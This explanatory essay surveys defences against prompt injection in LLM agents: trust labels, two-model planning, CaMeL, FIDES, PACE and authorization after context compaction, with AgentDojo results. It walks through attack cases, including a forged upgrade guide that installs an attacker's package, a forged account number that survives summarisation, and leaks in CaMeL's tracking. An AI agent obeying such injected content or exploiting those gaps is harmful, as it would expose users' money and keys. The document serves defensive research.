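Say a developer asks an assistant to upgrade the charting library. The upgrade guide recommends a compatibility package, and the policy for installing packages requires T for both the decision and the package name:

| Step | Label of the context | Label of the package name |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the upgrade | T | – |
| The documentation tool returns the guide | U | U |
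| The model requests installation of the package | U | U |
| The program checks the request | U, where the policy requires T | U, where the policy requires T |

The program blocks the installation. It would also do so if the guide were genuine, because the labels depend on the source, not the content. To be usable, the policy needs ways to release a blocked call.

One way is to compare the name with the project's lockfile, which lists the exact packages and versions the project already uses. If the name is there, the program discards the page's text and passes the installer the lockfile's entry, which is labeled T. The decision to install is still labeled U because the page prompted the call, so the policy also needs an exception for reinstalling listed packages. A forged page can then influence which listed packages the assistant reinstalls, but it can't add a new one. The program has to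 use the lockfile as it was before the session, because an assistant misled by the page might have edited it.

The lockfile won't contain a new compatibility package or an attacker's package, so the developer has to decide. The program can show the name and the page it came from and, if the developer confirms, relabel the name and the decision as T for this one call. Deliberately raising a label this way is called endorsement. It protects the developer only as far as they check the package, and people are poor at checking approval prompts.

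### Keeping the page away from the planner

In the example, the context became U as soon as the guide entered it. In 2023, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, proposed a way to avoid this called the dual-LLM, or two-model, pattern. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls without ever reading untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can't call tools. The program stores tool results and the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the planner refers to them by name.

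For the upgrade, the planner could request the guide, have the quarantined model extract the package name into a variable, and request installation of the package named there. The planner's context stays T, so the decision to install is T and only the name is U. A lockfile match for the name is now enough to release the call, and the decision needs no exception.

The pattern stops a forged guide from adding a task, such as uploading the developer's keys, because the model that chooses tasks never receives the guide. But the guide still supplies the package name, which the planner left blank, so checking the arguments is as important as protecting the choice of task.

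### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which a group including the first author of the AgentDojo benchmark introduced in 2025, has the planner write out the whole plan as a program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, and Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how it works:

1. The planner writes code for the task before it has seen any tool results.
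2. An interpreter runs the code and calls the tools.
3. Where the code needs something from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and returns a value.
4. The interpreter tracks the origins of each value and checks them against a policy before a sensitive call.
5. If the code fails, the planner receives a censored error message and tries again.

The plan can't depend on what the tools return. This works for requests whose steps are clear in advance, such as "send Ana the three latest reports". It works much less well for debugging, where an error message usually determines the next step.

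FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would lower the trust level of the planner's context. The planner can read the variable, but its context is then labeled U, which restricts what it may do afterwards.

Between these options, the planner can have the quarantined model answer in a fixed format. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request:

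1. The planner fetches the emails, whose text goes into a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request, with only "yes" or "no" allowed.
3. The planner reads this answer.
4. If it is "yes", the quarantined model puts the details of the meeting into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

A malicious email can cause a false "yes" or supply a wrong date, but a yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a new instruction. FIDES therefore includes each value's type in that value's label. A policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a short list, where it would reject untrusted free text.

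### What the tests found

Both systems' published results come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built it around simulated applications whose data an agent can read and change. The original version has 97 user tasks. Pairing them with attackers' goals in the same environment gives 629 security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Security cases |
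|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (bookings) | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |

Fixed code checks the final state of the environment, for instance whether money has moved. This avoids using a language model as the judge, since an injection might mislead that model too. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes.

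In tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 without policy checks and none with them. AgentDojo's own check still counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues attribute such cases to errors in that check or to actions their policies deliberately allow.

The perfect score is partly due to how the labels were assigned, because a data field was marked as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying such a system has no list of the fields attackers will use, and one wrongly trusted field could let an attack through. The result does show that enforcement works when the labels are right, which no tag inside a prompt has achieved against determined attackers.

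The cost was considerable. These are the percentages of tasks completed with no attack under way:

| Agent on GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |

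FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, except on travel tasks, where the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context and the variables only hinder the model. A better model helps, since many failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Other tasks failed because FIDES worked as intended. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions. A coding assistant would face the same problem when following a setup guide.

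Costa and colleagues also write that their test policies "do not check tool arguments". Under such a policy, the two-model version of the upgrade example would install the attacker's package, because the decision was trusted and the policy does not check the package's name.

Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models, running each of the 16 banking tasks three times. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs on GPT-5.2 and 34 on MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 on each model, and none of the attacks in the completed runs succeeded.

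### Asking the developer less often

These comparisons may be unfair to label-based systems, because Kolluri and colleagues point out that real agents already stop to ask permission. They count how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes with none. Their system, Prudentia, adds knowledge of the policies to FIDES, so that the planner can avoid steps that would trigger a prompt. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

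| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels, with approval only for policy violations | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. Similarly, a developer could endorse an upgrade guide and let the assistant carry out every step in it.

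A developer may give one endorsement more attention than ten prompts, but a mistake also does more harm, because any planted step the developer overlooks becomes trusted along with the rest of the guide. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will stop harmful calls, so their tests don't measure this risk. That assumption is doubtful, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command.

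### Gaps in the tracking

The guarantee also depends on the tracking software being correct. Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL that would be easy to miss in a code review. In a simplified version of one leak, a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. Its unchanged value still reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email that value to anyone.

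Another leak comes from the loop that restarts a failed plan, which runs outside CaMeL's tracking. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger many attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time. In a third case, inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it trusted. That flaw matters for forged results because assistants often build commands and file paths from strings.

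Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label that operations pass on to their results. They used the proof assistant Lean to check that untrusted inputs can't affect trusted results unless the program explicitly endorses those inputs. Like most proofs of this kind, theirs doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

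They also built Randori, an agent in LLMbda that first tests its plan on made-up data, so that error messages from real, untrusted data can't shape the final plan. The planner may mark certain values for endorsement, but only before it receives any outside data.

On GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. This comparison is limited because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and with only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are about 19 and 27 percentage points. Without endorsement, Randori's completed runs fell from 36 to 30 on one model and from 31 to 26 on another.

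Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan in advance was generally enough to stop the attack. The labels mattered mainly in the other 47 pairs, where the attacker could misuse a step that the plan already included.

Most coding tasks would probably fall into that harder group, because nearly every plan for a coding assistant includes editing files and running commands, which are usually all an attacker needs.

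### Influence that survives paraphrase

A system that labels everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted soon labels nearly everything that way. A more precise system would work out which sources influenced an action. Searching for copied words isn't enough, because a model may paraphrase a page, or the page may change which tool the model calls without any of its text appearing in the call.

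*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for such influence after the agent has acted. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and did. For each sensitive action, it compares the meaning of the arguments with that of earlier sources. If that finds nothing, it replaces or removes a suspected source and tests whether the model still makes the same call. It also saves labels with the agent's memory notes, so it can trace an action to a page the agent read in an earlier session.

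Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written themselves. About 92% of the influences it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES would block attacks. Cai and colleagues treat it as a system that follows known paths between tools, and count it as missing a case in which a poisoned search result changes the agent's choice of tool. But the original design treats any call made after the planner has read an untrusted page as untrusted, whether or not the page's content was paraphrased, and the policy can block it. NeuroTaint's advantage is that it shows which source mattered. It works offline, from logs, so it can help with an investigation but can't stop a package installation.

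Knowing what influenced a decision does not show whether the influence was legitimate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influences a decision from evidence that supports it. A genuine upgrade guide should influence the import line, but a false memory note can cause an action without giving a good reason for it. The survey also lists FIDES and NeuroTaint among the works that had not yet been peer-reviewed.

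### Permissions drawn from the request

A program can also ask whether the developer's request covers an action, whatever prompted it. PACE, the system by Li and colleagues that checks each tool call before it runs, combines this question with the tracking of origins. It works in four steps:

1. It freezes the proposed call, so that the arguments can't change during the check, and adds the call to a graph of earlier data and actions.
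2. It looks for paths in the graph from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe effect, and for the cheapest way to cut them, which may mean blocking the call.
3. It checks the call's effects against permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. These can limit the resources, the arguments, the budget and the time.
4. It carries out the chosen action and records the outcome for later checks.

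If the developer asks the assistant to "upgrade the charting library", PACE could let it install that library but not a second package that the guide recommends. "Get this project running" is harder to restrict, because a reasonable permission for it covers almost any package. The protection therefore depends on how specific the developer's request is.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three model families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points. When the researchers switched off parts of the system, they found that most of the security came from checking effects against the request.

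The paper proves its guarantees only for a strict version in which the final call must preserve the cut and pass the effect check. The tested version could restore calls that the path check had blocked, or repair a call and run it without a second full check, so the guarantees don't apply to these results. The tested version also recognises secrets by comparing text in a fixed set of encodings, so it can miss a paraphrase.

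An adaptive attacker failed on all 30 targets outside the user's authority, but 30 targets are too few to rule out a success rate of several per cent.

### When a summary replaces the developer's words

Permissions drawn from the developer's request are only as reliable as the program's record of that request. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to this record during compaction, the replacement of older turns with a summary, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded.

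This creates a problem for Progent, which has a model write a list of permitted actions based on the latest user message. After compaction, the latest user message is the summary, which mixes the user's words with text from documents and possibly from an attacker. The main tests used a modified Progent that writes a new list for each request, because a list fixed at the start kept the agent from completing most later tasks.

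In one test, the user gave a landlord's account number and asked about a notice. The attacker's notice stated a different account number as a fact and contained no instruction. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model wrote the permissions, the rate was 59%. Permissions based on the user's messages never allowed the payment.

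The summarising models were much better at spotting instructions than forged facts, which are harder to flag because they may look exactly like genuine ones. In another test, two recent OpenAI models flagged the injected instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any system that sees the text but not who wrote it. Let p_genuine and p_forged be the probabilities that the system accepts a genuine record and a forged one:

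**p_genuine − p_forged ≤ D**

D is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well any test could distinguish genuine records from forged ones. If D is 0.10 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If an attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, D is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. Overcoming this limit requires information about the author, not better prompts or summaries.

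One remedy is to give the agent and the permission system different inputs. The program authenticates each user message when it arrives and stores it word for word. The agent reads a summary, but the permission system receives only the complete, ordered list of the user's messages. If the list fails a check, the permission system allows no actions.

In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven attacks succeeded after compaction without this protection, and the agent completed nine tasks. With the protection, and with the summary presented as a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks. Without compaction it completed 27, so compaction reduced the number of tasks completed even with the protection.

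Enforcing origin labels outside the model wouldn't help a developer who pastes in a forged page, because anything the user pastes into a message is treated as the user's own words. It also isn't enough when the user lets a document supply a value. If a developer writes "use the registry named in the issue", whoever wrote the issue chooses the registry, and the program has to verify that person separately.

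OpenAI changed Codex's automatic reviewer to attribute summaries to the assistant. When the researchers rewrote a stored summary to include a request the user never made, the old reviewer approved 5 of 33 harmful calls and the new one approved none. CaMeL also did fairly well after compaction, with 3 successful attacks in 36 banking episodes, because it attaches authority to individual values rather than to a whole message.

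Memory notes also need origin labels. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares using a single label for a whole session with using a separate label for each note. With a single label, one web excerpt makes everything the agent remembers from that session untrusted. Separate labels keep more of the memory usable, but the program then has to work out which sources contributed to each note, and an attacker can write text that makes those sources harder to identify.

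### Why strict rules block coding work

In the case of the import error in report.py, a strict policy blocks the only actions the developer wanted. Once the documentation passage enters the context, every later decision is labeled U, so the assistant can't edit the import line or run the script.

Using two models helps a little. The planner could have the quarantined model write the new import line, then insert it into the file without reading it, if the edit policy accepts untrusted content. But report.py would then also be labeled U, and running it would mean running untrusted code. The error message from the first run may also contain outside text, in which case the planner can't read it to decide what to look up.

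Replacing the two labels with more detailed ones would help. Costa and colleagues describe integrity labels that list everyone who may have written the data, so the label on text derived from two sources lists the writers of both. Source verification could supply these labels, and a policy could then limit what each writer may influence. For example, it could accept import paths from a library's maintainers but not installation commands.

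Labels could also determine when other controls apply. An assistant could run an untrusted report.py in a sandbox without network access or keys, and need the developer's approval only to use the result outside the sandbox. This looks more practical than blocking every untrusted decision, though none of the tests above measured it on coding tasks.

Any such exception has to be explicit enough for someone to review. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules on when software may relax a label. It also finds that current tracking methods add substantial delay, which would accumulate over the dozens of tool calls in a long coding task.

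### Permitted actions with harmful content

Even correct labels and a strict check on decisions don't make the content of a permitted action safe. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. A malicious email can't change the recipient, but it can make the quarantined model write an empty summary.

Randori's two failures were of this kind. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed that request, as the user had told it to. One of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original tests worked the same way, and CaMeL's developers consider such attacks outside the threats it is meant to stop.

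For a coding assistant, the equivalent is insecure code. A policy that lets untrusted documentation shape an edit to report.py also allows an edit copied from a poisoned example that omits a security check. Requiring trusted content for every edit would prevent this, but then the assistant couldn't use the documentation. If the program keeps the labels with the code, they can still help a reviewer see which lines came from outside text and deserve a closer look.

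### How closely the benchmarks resemble coding

None of AgentDojo's four environments involves writing software, and its tools are narrow. A banking tool does little besides send money, so a policy can specify which arguments must come from a trusted origin. But a coding assistant's command line can do almost anything, and one command may read a file, install a package and contact a server. Enforcing a policy there would require analysing the command first to determine which parts need a trusted origin.

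AgentDojo's attacks are fairly easy to tell apart from its tasks. Its standard attack presents the malicious job as something to do before the user's own. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo places such text inside realistic emails and files, but the goals, such as sending calendar events to an outside server, usually have nothing to do with the user's request. A forged upgrade guide with one extra package is closer to the banking tasks in which payment instructions come from a file, and label-based systems either block those tasks or get them wrong.

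WASP, the other benchmark that Kolluri and colleagues used, includes a simulated GitLab site with attacks in its issues. Prudentia stopped all of these attacks without needing any approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote something, which the agent could do without reading the issue's text, whereas a coding assistant asked to fix an issue has to read it.

The newer benchmark AgentDyn may be a better guide. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes GitHub tasks, longer workflows and helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can't do well just by ignoring everything they write. Results for CaMeL, FIDES and PACE on tasks like these would show much more about their value to a developer than more results on banking tasks.
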